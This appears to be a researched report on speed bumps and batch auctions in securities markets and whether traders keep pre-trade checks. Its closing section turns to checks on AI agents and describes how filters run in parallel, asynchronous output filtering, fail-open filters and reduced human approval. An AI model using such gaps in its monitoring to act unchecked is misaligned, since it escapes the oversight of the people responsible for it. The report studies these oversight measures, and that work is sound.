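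Neither study can isolate the effect of the delay, because Alpha changed its fees at the same time. Most exchanges pay traders who post offers and charge those who accept them, and Alpha switched to doing the reverse. Brokers for individual investors mostly accept offers, so the payment alone could have attracted them. Market makers may offer better prices to trade with individuals, because individuals seldom have newer information than they do. Anderson and colleagues attribute the improvement to an increase in trading by individuals, which the fees could have caused without any delay.

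The most favourable evidence comes from Eurex, the German exchange described earlier. In June 2019 it began adding a delay of one or three milliseconds to orders in French and German share options that would otherwise have traded immediately. An option is a right to buy or sell something, usually a share, at a set price by a set date. France's financial regulator, the Autorité des Marchés Financiers (2021), compared French options that also traded on a rival exchange, Euronext, with options that traded only on Eurex.

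For options traded on both exchanges, spreads narrowed on Eurex and the amount on offer rose. Euronext, which had no delay, improved too. This contradicts a model by Brolley and Cimon (2020), in which fast traders move to the exchange without a delay and make trading there more expensive for everyone else. The regulator suggested that the fast traders who moved to Euronext competed harder with one another, or that they sent orders there more slowly than before. A simpler possibility is that something else made these options cheaper to trade on both exchanges. The regulator wanted more time to confirm the effect on Euronext.

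For options that traded only on Eurex, the gap between the best advertised prices narrowed, but neither the effective spread that investors paid nor the amount on offer changed significantly. If the delay had protected market makers equally well in both groups, these options should also have become cheaper to trade. Perhaps market makers who faced no rival exchange kept more of the benefit.

NYSE American, a smaller exchange in the New York Stock Exchange group, copied IEX's 350-microsecond delay in July 2017 and later removed it. The Melbourne review includes no study of either change, so this case doesn't show whether the delay slowed the race.

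The European exchange Aquis went further in February 2016, when it banned firms that trade with their own money from accepting other traders' offers. Aramian and Comerton-Forde compare the ban to an infinite delay. Qu (2023) found that spreads on Aquis fell by 11% and adverse selection by 16%, with no harm to other exchanges. But Aquis lifted the ban in 2023, saying that the absence of fast traders had eventually reduced liquidity and made orders take longer to complete. Its chief executive said that clients now cared more about trading quickly than about whom they traded with.

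Speed bumps and similar protections have usually made trading cheaper on the exchanges that adopted them, but their effect on whole markets is uncertain. Most of these exchanges were small, and some changed several rules at once. They also designed their protections to attract business, so the results may not apply to a delay that a regulator imposes on everyone.

### Did traders spend less on speed?

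A fall in spreads does not prove that traders stopped buying faster equipment. Firms keep their spending secret, and they may buy equipment for many reasons besides an exchange's rules. Khapko and Zoican therefore tested the question in a laboratory with 56 students at the University of Toronto. The students played in groups of three, except for two groups of four. Each group played 32 rounds, the first four for practice.

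In each round, students competed to trade at an outdated price. The student whose order arrived first made the whole profit of 100 experimental coins, but if a computer playing the market maker cancelled first, nobody earned anything. Before each round, the students received 10 or 20 coins, which they could keep or spend on speed. An order from a student who spent nothing took five seconds to arrive on average, the same as the computer's cancellation. Spending everything reduced the average to between half a second and two seconds, depending on the group.

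The researchers then added delays that averaged one, three or five seconds. Some were symmetric and some applied only to the students, and within each kind some were fixed and some random. On average, the students spent this share of their coins on speed:

| Delay | Fixed | Random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | – |
| Symmetric | 75% | 71% |
| Asymmetric | 60% | 59% |

Asymmetric delays reduced spending by about 20%. Symmetric delays made no statistically significant difference, as the arrival times in the earlier example would suggest.

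The mathematics of the experiment explains why an asymmetric delay discourages spending. With a fixed delay on the students only,

chance of winning = chance that the computer has not cancelled by the end of the delay × chance of winning without a delay

The computer's cancellation arrived at a random time, five seconds into the round on average. An old price had an 82% chance of surviving a one-second delay, 55% for three seconds and 37% for five. The benefit of extra speed falls in the same proportion, so less of it is worth buying. The students cut their spending by about a further 8% for each additional two seconds of fixed, asymmetric delay.

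Some spending remained because the students were racing one another as well as the computer. Competition among traders is also the main limit of asymmetric delays on real exchanges. The delays make an outdated offer less likely to still be there when orders arrive, but if it is, whoever arrives first still takes all of it.

In a model by Aoyagi (2019), random delays can encourage traders to buy more speed and can worsen adverse selection. Khapko and Zoican's own model also predicts more spending on speed when a random delay applies to everyone. In that model, each trader draws a separate delay. Extra speed becomes more valuable to a trader when rivals draw long delays and less valuable when the trader draws one, and the gain outweighs the loss.

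The students did not behave this way. They spent slightly less with random symmetric delays than with none, though the difference could be chance. The prediction may also depend on how large the random part of the delay is compared with the time gaps between traders. Suppose an exchange delayed each order by a separate random time between one and three milliseconds. A trader with a ten-microsecond lead over one rival would normally win every time, but with these delays would win only about 50.5% of races, so paying for such a small lead would make little sense. In the experiment, by contrast, the students could save several seconds, about as long as the delays.

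Real firms might cut their spending by more or less than 20%. The effect could be smaller because the experiment had only one market, whereas a firm that faces a delay on one exchange can still use its fast equipment on all the others. But real delays are much longer relative to the gaps between competitors, which could make the effect larger. The longest fixed delay in the experiment equalled the computer's average reaction time, while Eurex's shortest is at least 100 times the usual winning margin in the London races. The students also had little to lose, because they could spend at most 20 coins to compete for 100.

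An exchange could instead reduce what traders gain from being fastest. Brolley and Zoican (2023) propose a fee on fast traders who accept offers during sudden bursts of messages, when offers are most likely to be out of date. In their analysis, the fee reduces latency arbitrage and earns the exchange more than colocation does. Aramian and Comerton-Forde caution that confirming these benefits would require data from an exchange that had introduced such a fee.

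### Which delays did American regulators allow?

An American exchange needs the SEC's approval for a speed bump. The decision affects traders who never chose to use that exchange, because brokers and other exchanges generally have to respect the best price displayed anywhere in the country. If a delayed exchange displays that price, an order may have to go there, even though the offer could disappear before the order gets through the delay.

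Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange and the exchange operator BATS opposed IEX's application for this reason among others. Critics argued that IEX's delay broke the SEC's rule against intentional delays, according to Fortune (2016). The SEC approved IEX in June 2016. At first IEX used its repricing technology only for orders hidden from other traders.

The SEC was less willing to accept a delay on everyone who wanted to trade. In 2019 the exchange operator Cboe proposed a delay of up to four milliseconds for its EDGA exchange. The delay would have applied to every incoming order that could trade immediately, but not to market makers changing or canceling their offers. The SEC's *Recommendation of the Investor Advocate* (2019), written by the official who represents investors within the agency, warned that the plan would harm most investors.

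The opponents of Cboe's plan included high-speed traders, who had an interest in defeating it, but also large investors such as BlackRock. The plan would have delayed a pension fund buying shares to hold for 20 years by as much as a firm with a microwave link. In February 2020 the SEC rejected the proposal as discriminatory and said Cboe had not shown that it was "sufficiently tailored" to its purpose of improving the offers on display, as Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities, BlackRock Win Battle Over Stock Speed Bump* reported.

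Six months later the SEC approved a narrower form of protection. IEX had asked to reprice publicly displayed orders through a new order type called D-Limit. IEX's software monitors other exchanges for signs that a price is about to change. When it detects them, it switches on a signal for about two milliseconds, and only during that time does it reprice D-Limit orders that the change would leave out of date.

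To support its case, IEX reported that its signal was on for 0.007% of the trading day, less than two seconds, yet 24% of the trading on IEX took place in that time. An ordinary investor would trade in those moments only rarely and by luck, so the concentration suggests that fast traders were aiming for them. Citadel Securities, one of the largest trading firms, challenged the approval in court, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it in 2022 and accepted the SEC's view that latency arbitrage harms the market.

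The two decisions show what the SEC wanted from a speed bump. Both plans favoured people who post offers over people who accept them. EDGA's would have done so all day, while D-Limit did so during brief periods when offers were likely to be out of date.

### IEX Options

In January 2025 IEX asked to extend the same approach to options. Market makers are especially exposed there because American exchanges list about 1.5 million options, compared with about 11,000 shares and other equity securities. When one share price moves, a market maker may have to change hundreds or thousands of option prices, and a fast trader can profit from any one that is out of date.

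The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Investors Exchange LLC; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2025) explains how the new exchange protects market makers. All incoming messages pass through a 350-microsecond delay. Meanwhile, IEX's software compares share prices with option prices on other exchanges, using a standard formula for valuing options. If the software predicts that an option's price will move against a market maker, it cancels or reprices that market maker's offer, following preset instructions. It then cannot act again on the same side of the same option for at least 200 microseconds.

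The protection is optional, and only market makers can use it. In return, an ordinary market maker on the exchange must keep offers to buy and sell open for 60% of the trading day, and a specialist, the main market maker in an option, must do so for 90%.

Citadel Securities went to court again, objecting that the protection is one-sided. If a market maker offers an option at $2.00 and a rise in the share price makes it worth $2.10, IEX withdraws the offer or raises its price. If the option's value falls to $1.90 instead, IEX leaves the offer at $2.00 and a customer can still overpay. Citadel also complained that other exchanges would have to send customers' orders to offers that IEX might withdraw. Competing exchanges made similar objections to the SEC, and one called the offers "maybe quotations".

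The court rejected the challenge in May 2026. Rosenbaum reasoned that an order has not reached the exchange until it leaves the coil, so the software never cancels a completed match. An offer can disappear while an order is on its way to any exchange. The court also accepted the SEC's prediction that protected market makers would offer better prices, which would benefit customers who never use the protection.

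That prediction is reasonable, but the ruling does not prove it. The court decided only whether the SEC had acted reasonably, not whether its view of competition was the best one. IEX could not provide trading data from its options exchange because the exchange had not opened. It estimated that the software would affect offers for less than 0.001% of the trading day on average, but could affect them for up to 0.2% of the day, or about 47 seconds, for some options.

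Much of the remaining evidence came from five options market makers who told the SEC that latency arbitrage was a serious problem. One said it spent at least $10 million a year on reducing trades at outdated prices but had not eliminated them. Another, Volant Trading, said the cost of keeping up with faster rivals had forced it out of the business. These firms stood to gain from the plan, just as Citadel, which handles about 30% of American trading in options on shares, stood to lose. But the five firms' accounts are consistent with the theory that market makers have to buy speed to defend themselves.

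IEX Options opened on 2 October 2026. By then, IEX's share exchange handled more than 4% of all American share trading, or about 8.5% of trading on exchanges, according to OCC (2026), the clearing house for American options. IEX has grown since the early studies, but most trading still takes place without its delay.

### Did firms restore their checks?

None of this research tested whether slower trading leads firms to run more checks. Aramian and Comerton-Forde list what each study in their review measured. The list consists mainly of spreads, the amount on offer, trading volume and the accuracy of prices, plus spending on speed in the one laboratory experiment. It does not include pre-trade checks, faulty orders or accidents. A firm that bought less speed might use the extra time to test its orders properly, or it might save the money.

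There are reasons to expect only a small effect. A symmetric delay gives nobody extra time, because orders from a firm that checks them still arrive after orders from a firm that does not. An asymmetric delay gives time to market makers but not to the traders racing to accept their offers. Simple checks now run so fast in hardware that a market maker would rarely need the extra milliseconds for them. It could use the extra time for a slower check, such as adding up its position across several exchanges, but only on exchanges with the delay. Most firms trade on many exchanges and would probably not build a separate set of checks for one.

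An exchange could use the delay to run slower checks, since every order has to wait anyway and none would lose its place. But exchanges with speed bumps also compete for customers, and IEX relaxed one human check shortly before its options exchange opened. The check concerned firms that repeatedly break their own trading limits. When a firm reaches a set number of breaches, between 25 and 100, IEX cancels all the firm's orders and blocks new ones. Under the original rule, the firm could start trading again only after "nonautomated contact" with the exchange, meaning a person had to get in touch.

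In August 2026 IEX changed the rule to accept an automated message instead. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Investors Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2026) explains that several firms planning to join preferred to automate the process, and that other options exchanges already allowed it. IEX did not mention latency, and its motive may well have been convenience. The same filing made another control stricter. Firms could previously choose to receive only a warning when they broke a single limit, but IEX now always cancels and blocks their orders in the options concerned. Still, after dozens of breaches, a firm's computer can now ask to resume trading without a person first finding out what went wrong.

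## Did batch auctions slow the race?

A batch auction collects orders over an interval and matches them all at one price, so arriving a few microseconds before a rival usually gains nothing. In a laboratory, people who traded through batch auctions bought far less speed than those who traded continuously. The evidence from real exchanges is less direct. When Taiwan replaced its auctions with continuous trading in 2020, market makers lost more to adverse selection, but researchers did not measure what firms spent on speed.

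### One auction, step by step

Suppose an exchange holds an auction every 100 milliseconds. During the interval, traders can send, change or cancel orders without seeing anyone else's. At the end, the exchange adds up how many shares buyers would take and sellers would supply at each price. In this invented example, the totals are:

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that would trade |
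|---|---|---|---|
| £10.00 | 1,800 | 400 | 400 |
| £10.01 | 1,200 | 700 | 700 |
| £10.02 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |
| £10.03 | 500 | 1,600 | 500 |

More shares can trade at £10.02 than at any other price, so all trades happen at £10.02. A buyer who offered £10.03 pays only £10.02, and a seller who would have accepted £10.00 receives £10.02. Sellers who asked for less than £10.02 sell all 700 of their shares. Those who asked for exactly £10.02 offered 500 shares but can sell only 100 between them. The exchange can first fill any of these orders left over from earlier auctions, then choose among the rest at random.

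Suppose a market maker has an offer of 1,000 shares at £10.02 waiting from an earlier auction, and news lifts the share's value to £10.05. As in the speed bump example, one rival's order arrives 100 microseconds after the news, the market maker's cancellation after 108 and a second rival's order after 112. In a continuous market, the first rival buys at the old price. In the auction, all three messages normally arrive well before the interval ends, and the exchange removes the cancelled offer before it calculates a price.

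The first rival's lead matters only if the interval ends after its order arrives and before the cancellation does. The news would have to come between 100 and 108 microseconds before the end, and the chance of that is

lead ÷ length of interval = 8 ÷ 100,000 = 0.008%

The lead therefore decides the outcome for about one piece of news in 12,500, whereas in a continuous market it decides every race.

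The auction also helps a market maker that misses the news completely. Its old offer stays in the auction, but the two rivals have to bid against each other for it. If one bids £10.03 and the other £10.04, the higher bidder gets the shares at £10.04, even if its order arrived last. The market maker loses 1p a share instead of 3p.

### People bought less speed in the laboratory

*Experiments in High-Frequency Trading* (Aldrich and López Vargas, 2019) compared the two designs with 144 participants at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who traded in groups of six. Each participant directed a computer program and could switch it at any moment between making a market, taking other people's outdated offers and staying out. Participants could also pay a per-second fee to cut their program's delay from 0.5 seconds to 0.1. Half the groups traded continuously, and half traded in auctions held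 every three seconds.

The researchers created three kinds of market. In the calm market, the asset's value jumped about once every four seconds. In the two volatile markets, it jumped about once a second, and one of these had more investors and a higher price for speed. Each table cell gives the result for continuous trading first and auctions second. Spreads and price changes are in experimental currency.

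| | Calm | Volatile, few investors | Volatile, more investors, costlier speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants buying speed | 56% / 20% | 69% / 32% | 69% / 21% |
| Participants taking outdated offers | 31% / 21% | 58% / 15% | 50% / 14% |
| Participants making a market | 54% / 78% | 30% / 79% | 40% / 73% |
| Narrowest spread on offer | 0.23 / 0.10 | 0.68 / 0.18 | 0.71 / 0.15 |
| Volatility of price changes between trades | 2.5 / 0.6 | 4.6 / 1.0 | 6.7 / 1.1 |

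Purchases of speed fell by more than half under batch auctions in every kind of market. Trading also became cheaper, and prices stayed closer to the asset's true value. Asymmetric delays in the Toronto experiment cut spending on speed by only about a fifth, but the two experiments differed too much for a precise comparison.

Theory predicted a bigger change, in which everyone would buy speed in continuous markets and nobody would in auctions. Some participants may still have bought it in auctions because the experiment made speed unusually useful. Their lead of 0.4 seconds was 13% of the three-second interval. A lead of eight microseconds is only 0.008% of a 100-millisecond interval, so real traders would have less reason to buy it.

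The software had two faults. When orders in the same auction had the same price, it gave priority to the earlier one instead of choosing at random. This gave participants an extra reason to buy speed, so it probably made the auctions look slightly worse. The auction screen also showed how many people had chosen each role and bought speed, which the other screen did not. Aldrich and López Vargas consider this difference small because participants could work out most of this from the rest of the display.

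A more serious limitation is that all news in the experiment was public. On a real exchange, some investors know things that market makers do not, and an auction can't eliminate the market makers' losses from trading with them. Each group also had only one market, so nobody could use a fast connection to trade on a continuous exchange instead.

### When Taiwan gave up its auctions

Until 2020 the Taiwan Stock Exchange was the only large exchange that traded mainly through batch auctions. Between 2010 and 2014 it cut the interval between auctions in four steps, from 25 seconds to 5. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that these cuts improved the market overall. The improvement does not show that the best interval is zero, because even five seconds is much longer than the fraction of a second that some economists favour.

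The exchange switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. It expected trading to become more efficient and wanted to give investors more information before they traded. The Taipei Times (2020) said the timing could have been better because the pandemic sell-off had just cut the value of Taiwanese shares by US$340 billion in two weeks. Anyone studying the switch therefore has to separate its effects from those of the pandemic.

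In *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) matched the 100 largest Taiwanese companies with Korean companies of similar market value, trading volume and volatility. South Korea already had continuous trading, and the pandemic reached it at about the same time as Taiwan. They measured how Taiwanese shares changed relative to Korean ones between two periods, November 2019 to January 2020 and May to July 2020, which leave out the worst of the sell-off.

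The effective spread rose by 5%. The part due to adverse selection rose by 36%, as the theory of the race predicts. The rest, which covers market makers' other costs and their profits, fell by 11%. Market makers could now sell unwanted shares at any moment instead of waiting up to five seconds, which may have made their inventories cheaper to manage.

These estimates are not quite consistent. Before the switch, adverse selection averaged 4.7 basis points and the rest of the spread averaged 17.7. A 36% rise in adverse selection adds about 1.7 basis points and an 11% fall in the rest removes about 1.9, so the total should have fallen slightly rather than risen. The mismatch may arise because the researchers scaled and estimated each measure separately. The unadjusted averages for Taiwan do add up, and they also show a 5% rise in the total. Even so, the rise in adverse selection is more certain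 than the rise in what investors paid.

The effects were concentrated in busy shares. Among the third of companies whose shares traded least, adverse selection rose, but the other savings cancelled it out, so trading costs did not change. Prices became no more accurate overall, as some measures of accuracy improved and others got worse.

Trading volume rose by 5.8%. Indriawan and colleagues think latency arbitrage was the likely cause, since every successful attempt to take an old offer is also a trade. According to the abstract of a later version of the study, which Shkilko presented in December 2022, some ordinary trading was lost but arbitrage grew by more (University of Technology Sydney, 2022).

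The data did not include failed messages, which had revealed the races in London, so the researchers inferred latency arbitrage from prices. Taiwan's taxes make this inference less certain. Sellers pay a tax of 30 basis points, or 15 if they are market makers. In London, race profits were only about 2 basis points of the volume traded in races, which would not cover either tax. Some Taiwanese shares have larger minimum price steps, so races there may be worth more. But some of the extra adverse selection may have come from traders who already wanted to buy or sell and used the new system to choose when to trade.

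### Why Citadel Securities reached the opposite conclusion

Citadel Securities' *Why Do Most Markets Trade Continuously Rather Than In Auctions?* (2022) examines the same switch and concludes that it benefited investors. The two studies used different methods:

| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Korean shares, matched one by one | Hong Kong's market as a whole |
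| Period | Three months before and three after, with a gap | The full year before and the full year after |
| Measure of trading cost | Trade prices compared with the best prices on offer | Size of price moves over two minutes |
| Trading cost | Up 5% | Down |
| Shares on offer | Down 3% at the best prices (weak evidence) | More than doubled across the five best prices |
| Volatility | Up 5% (daily range) | Down 18% (two-minute moves) |
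| Volume | Up 6% | Up 15% |

Citadel had no direct measure of the spread during the auction years, so it used volatility. It estimated that narrower spreads and the extra shares on offer saved investors between 550 million and 1.36 billion Taiwan dollars a year. But volatility is a poor substitute for the spread, because news and large orders also move prices over two minutes, and prices can become steadier while the spread widens. Indriawan and colleagues instead used the best unfilled orders that the exchange published after each auction, which are much closer to an ordinary quote.

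The comparison with Hong Kong is also rough. Two-minute volatility in Taiwan fell by only 5.5%. The 18% figure comes from adding Hong Kong's 12.5% rise, on the assumption that Taiwan's volatility would have risen by the same percentage without the switch. Hong Kong's initial volatility was only about a fifth of Taiwan's, so a small absolute change there is a large percentage change. Volume rose by 95% in Taiwan and 80% in Hong Kong, and Citadel subtracts one from the other to get 15%. Dividing 1.95 by 1.80 instead gives an extra rise of about 8% relative to Hong Kong, which is much closer to the academics' estimate.

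Citadel's best evidence is the increase in shares on offer, since Hong Kong had no similar increase. The average number of shares on offer within the five best prices rose from about 600,000 to 1.3 million, and it rose fourfold to fivefold for the 30 busiest stocks. This would help someone with a large order. However, part of the increase may reflect a difference in the data, because the published auction data showed only the orders left after matching, while a continuous order book includes offers that are about to trade.

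Citadel Securities is a large market maker whose business depends on fast, continuous markets, and it has twice sued the SEC over IEX's protections against latency arbitrage. Its methods should therefore be checked, but its data shouldn't be dismissed. The firm cites two academic studies of Taiwan for background facts but does not discuss their findings on spreads. *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* (Eibelshäuser and Smetak, 2022) reports that the second study, by Riccò and Wang (2020), found lower spreads and lower volume under the auctions. The academic evidence on trading costs is more convincing than Citadel's. All three studies found that continuous trading increased volume.

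### Europe's auctions run beside the continuous market

European exchanges offer a different kind of batch auction, usually called a periodic auction, alongside continuous trading. The EU securities regulator's *Call for evidence on the market structure of European equity markets* (ESMA, 2026) explains that these auctions last only milliseconds and have no timetable. An auction starts when someone submits an order or the system finds a possible match. Traders often tie their orders to the best prices on the main exchange or across Europe.

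According to ESMA, the auctions accounted for 3.1% of European share trading by value in 2022 and 6.2% in 2025, reaching 7.9% in the last quarter of 2025. Over the same years, continuous trading with publicly displayed orders fell from about 54% to 45%. *Liquidity Landscape Q2* (2026), by the trading firm Liquidnet, calculates market share from a different total and reports that continuous trading was still losing share in the spring of 2026, partly to periodic auctions.

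Much of this growth followed limits on dark trading, in which nobody displays orders in advance, so it does not prove that traders wanted to escape the speed race. The European Union first capped dark trading in individual shares in 2018, and some of the affected business moved to periodic auctions, which had previously handled less than 0.1% of trading. A revised cap began to restrict trading in October 2025. The *Equity Primary Markets and Trading Report* from AFME, a trade association for banks, describes how dark trading fell and periodic auctions grew soon afterwards. Still, Eibelshäuser and Smetak cite a 2021 study of British shares in which the use of auctions rose along with latency arbitrage, so some slower traders may have moved to auctions for protection.

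Zhang and Ibikunle (2023), in *The market quality effects of sub-second frequent batch auctions*, studied the auctions' effects by comparing shares that the first cap affected with shares it did not. Most periodic auctions then took place on Cboe's European exchange, where they lasted at most 100 milliseconds. Zhang and Ibikunle found that more trading through auctions reduced adverse selection, as the theory predicts, but made shares more expensive to trade and prices less accurate.

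The finding about the ease of trading is fragile. In a 2020 draft, Zhang and Ibikunle had concluded that the auctions made trading easier but only partly offset the damage from the cap. The effects of the cap and the auctions are hard to separate because both changed at once. The fall in adverse selection appears in both versions, but in the draft only for the most heavily traded shares.

Even if the auctions work well, they protect only the orders sent to them. Suppose a market maker offers 1,000 shares at £10.02 in an auction and another 1,000 at the same price on a continuous exchange. When news raises the value to £10.05, the market maker has up to 100 milliseconds to withdraw the first offer but only microseconds to withdraw the second. A rival that buys the second 1,000 shares in time can make the same £30 as before, so the market maker and its rivals still need their fastest connections.

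The auctions could also make the continuous market slightly worse. If slow investors move to the auctions, market makers on the continuous exchange lose some of the trades that cover their losses to fast traders, and they may widen their spreads. Since traders often tie their auction orders to prices on other exchanges, these wider spreads could affect the auctions too. This might help explain why Zhang and Ibikunle found less adverse selection but no general improvement, though they did not test this explanation.

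### Why have so few exchanges switched?

Budish, Lee and Shim (2019) argue in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that exchanges have little reason to adopt batch auctions, even if the auctions save investors money and might attract customers, because exchanges profit from the race. They sell colocation and fast data feeds, which traders buy because a small lead is valuable. An auction that made the lead almost worthless would reduce what traders pay for these services.

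Batch auctions can save investors money but reduce the income of the exchange that has to choose them. Suppose, for illustration, that an exchange earns £10 million a year from trading fees and £15 million from fast connections and data. If auctions cut its income from connections and data by two-thirds, the exchange would have to double its fee income to make up the loss. Investors would save money through narrower spreads, but the exchange would receive none of that saving unless it could raise its fees or win more business.

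The Taiwanese evidence suggests that fee revenue is a second motive for exchanges to favor continuous trading. Exchanges charge fees on trades, and continuous trading increased the number of shares traded even though it probably made trading more expensive. Indriawan and colleagues conclude that exchanges are unlikely to give up continuous trading willingly. But revenue may not have been the Taiwan exchange's reason for switching, since the change had wide support and took a decade to complete.

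Citadel argues more simply that most markets trade continuously because investors are better off that way. In an auction, investors must wait to learn whether they have traded and cannot accept a firm offer on the spot. Eibelshäuser and Smetak summarise several academic versions of this objection. Fricke and Gerig (2018) found that uncertainty about whether an order will trade makes cautious investors worse off, and put the best interval between auctions for American shares at about half a second. Du and Zhu (2017) concluded that a couple of auctions a second would be best, because longer gaps delay useful trades and more frequent auctions lead traders to hold back part of what they want to buy or sell.

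Eibelshäuser and Smetak add their own objection, which applies when some investors have private information. Suppose a share seems to be worth £10.00, but each order to buy is evidence that it is worth 1p more. One or two such orders will arrive, with equal probability. A seller with two shares could ask £10.01 for the first and £10.02 for the second and break even, because one order would set the price at £10.01 and two would set it at £10.02 for both shares.

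The seller can do better by asking £10.015 for the first share. If one order arrives, it earns 0.5p. If two arrive, both shares still sell at £10.02 and it loses nothing. Competition does not remove this profit. A rival that offered a share at £10.012 would earn 0.2p if one order arrived. But if two arrived, the rival and the seller would each sell one share at £10.015 when it was worth £10.02, and the rival would lose 0.5p. In a continuous market, a seller can raise its price between the first order and the second, so it does not need this extra margin.

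In their model, continuous trading is therefore cheaper when trading is busy and privately informed orders are common compared with public news. Auctions are cheaper in the opposite case. The problem would disappear if traders could make their auction orders depend on how many more shares others want to buy than to sell. This objection weakens the claim that auctions are always better for investors, but the race still costs investors money in the model.

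Waiting for an auction may do less harm than critics fear. *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks* (Jagannathan, 2022) took orders from a continuous market and matched them in auctions one second apart. The trades and prices were nearly the same as in the continuous market. With auctions a minute apart, price crashes became much less severe. But the orders came from people trading continuously, who would probably have behaved differently in an auction.

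Exchanges' actions so far fit the argument of Budish, Lee and Shim fairly well. Cboe runs periodic auctions in Europe, and in March 2021 the SEC approved its plan to hold them on BYX, one of its smaller American exchanges. In both places Cboe planned to run the auctions alongside continuous trading, so it could attract investors who wanted protection and keep selling speed to everyone else. Most exchanges still reward speed despite the growth of IEX, plausibly because they earn revenue from it and perhaps also because auctions have drawbacks.

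### Would auctions leave time for checks?

In principle, a batch auction reduces the pressure to shorten or remove blocking checks more than a speed bump does, because the market maker and its rivals can all check their orders without losing priority, as long as they finish before the interval ends.

In a batch auction, a check hurts a firm only when it makes an order miss the auction. With an interval of 100 milliseconds, a check lasting 50 microseconds would do so for one piece of news in 2,000. A check that took 10 milliseconds, perhaps because it needed the firm's position from another city, would do so for one in ten. In Taiwan's old five-second auctions, the same check would have done so for only one in 500, and a firm would have gained almost nothing by dropping it, though approval by a person would still have taken too long.

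This benefit depends on auctions replacing continuous trading. As with speed bumps, a firm that also trades on continuous exchanges has little reason to build slower checks just for the roughly 8% of European trading that goes through periodic auctions.

None of the evidence on batch auctions shows whether firms would use the extra time to check orders. Participants in the laboratory could choose a role, a spread and a faster connection, but they could not check orders and had no faulty ones to catch. In Taiwan, every trading firm lost up to five seconds of waiting time on the same day. This was a good opportunity to see whether firms then weakened their checks, but Indriawan and colleagues studied prices and trading volume instead, as did Citadel Securities.

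## Are checks on AI assistants and agents being weakened to save time?

Some checks on AI assistants and agents are being weakened to save time. Developers offer filters that run while an AI model is already answering, and users of coding agents increasingly let the agent act without asking them first. At one software company, the share of code changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Most of this happened because people found the checks slow or tedious, or had too little time to do them. There is little evidence that anyone dropped a check because they were losing out to a faster rival. Some of the automatic checks that replaced people also seem to catch more than the people did.

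### Where the checks sit

An AI agent works in a loop. The model reads a request and proposes a tool call, such as a command to cancel an order. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which proposes another call or writes its reply.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to cancel an order. The table shows where the shop could put checks, with invented times.

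| Step | Time for the step | Possible check | Time the check adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request arrives | – | Filter on the request | 0.5 seconds |
| The model proposes to cancel the order | 3 seconds | Automatic review of the tool call | 1 second |
| | | Approval by a member of staff | 30 seconds or more |
| The software cancels the order | 1 second | Scan of the result | 0.5 seconds |
| The model writes its reply | 3 seconds | Filter on the reply | 0.5 seconds |

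The job takes 7 seconds without checks and 9.5 seconds with all the automatic ones. The difference grows when an agent makes many tool calls. In a coding job with 40 calls, automatic review would add 40 seconds. Human approval would add 20 minutes if the person is watching the screen, and more if the agent has to wait for them to return.

Anthropic and OpenAI give only a rough idea of how much delay their automatic reviewers add. Anthropic expects its reviewer to have a small effect on latency, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code*. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI monitors the delay from its own reviewer, but gives no figure. In early 2026, Anthropic's coding agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*,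 2026). A 30-second approval would be a long wait in a job of that length.

### Filters that run while the model works

OpenAI's toolkit for building agents checks a user's request in parallel by default. In OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the documentation for these checks, the company explains that this keeps latency low, but that "the model may already have consumed tokens or run tools" by the time a check fails. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process and customers pay for.)

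In the shop example, a parallel filter saves the customer half a second and normally does no harm, because it finishes well before the model proposes the cancellation. But if the filter is overloaded and takes five seconds, the software cancels the order before the filter rejects the request. The toolkit then stops the agent, and somebody has to restore the order.

Developers can change one setting to make the agent wait for the filter. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends this when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and recommends running both at once when low latency matters more. Its sample code makes the agent wait. Developers can also add a check that runs before every call to a tool they have written. These checks do not cover some of OpenAI's ready-made tools, including those for operating a computer and running commands.

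Running checks in parallel doesn't have to weaken them. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* describes how to run several filters at the same time. If one filter takes 0.4 seconds and another 0.5, the request waits 0.5 seconds instead of 0.9, and both still finish before the model starts.

Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models offers a weaker check on what a model writes. Many products display a model's reply as it is written, a few characters at a time. The service normally holds back each chunk of text until a filter has checked it, so the reply arrives in bursts. With the optional asynchronous filter, the service sends the text immediately and checks it afterwards.

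Microsoft restricted this option at first. Zarfati (2023) wrote in *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service* that customers would have to apply and get approval, because some harmful text could reach users before the filter caught it. Six months later, in May 2024, the company opened it to all customers of the service. The entry in Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service* mentions better latency as the filter's benefit but gives no reason for dropping the approval requirement.

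According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the warning arrives within about 1,000 characters (roughly 170 words) of the offending text. In the company's example, a user asks for the lyrics of a famous song. The service stops after the filter has examined characters 65 to 1,056, so nearly 1,000 characters of lyrics could already be on the screen. Microsoft advises customers to have their own software remove such text, and warns that its copyright commitment to customers may not cover text the filter flags late. A customer who chooses the faster filter may therefore bear more of the loss from a copyright claim, which is a reason to keep the slower one.

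The slower filter remains the default, and Microsoft recommends it for chatbots that serve the public in regulated industries. Customers still need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off. However, if the default filter breaks down or cannot finish in time, Microsoft completes the request without filtering and reports this in an error message. By contrast, OpenAI recommends that developers of cybersecurity agents block an action if the reviewer doesn't respond in time.

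Some developers choose the faster filter to avoid the delay. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page, passes on advice from users who fixed slow, uneven replies by switching to it. But documentation like this shows only that an option exists, and Microsoft's guide does not show how many customers have chosen it.

### Why coding agents ask less often

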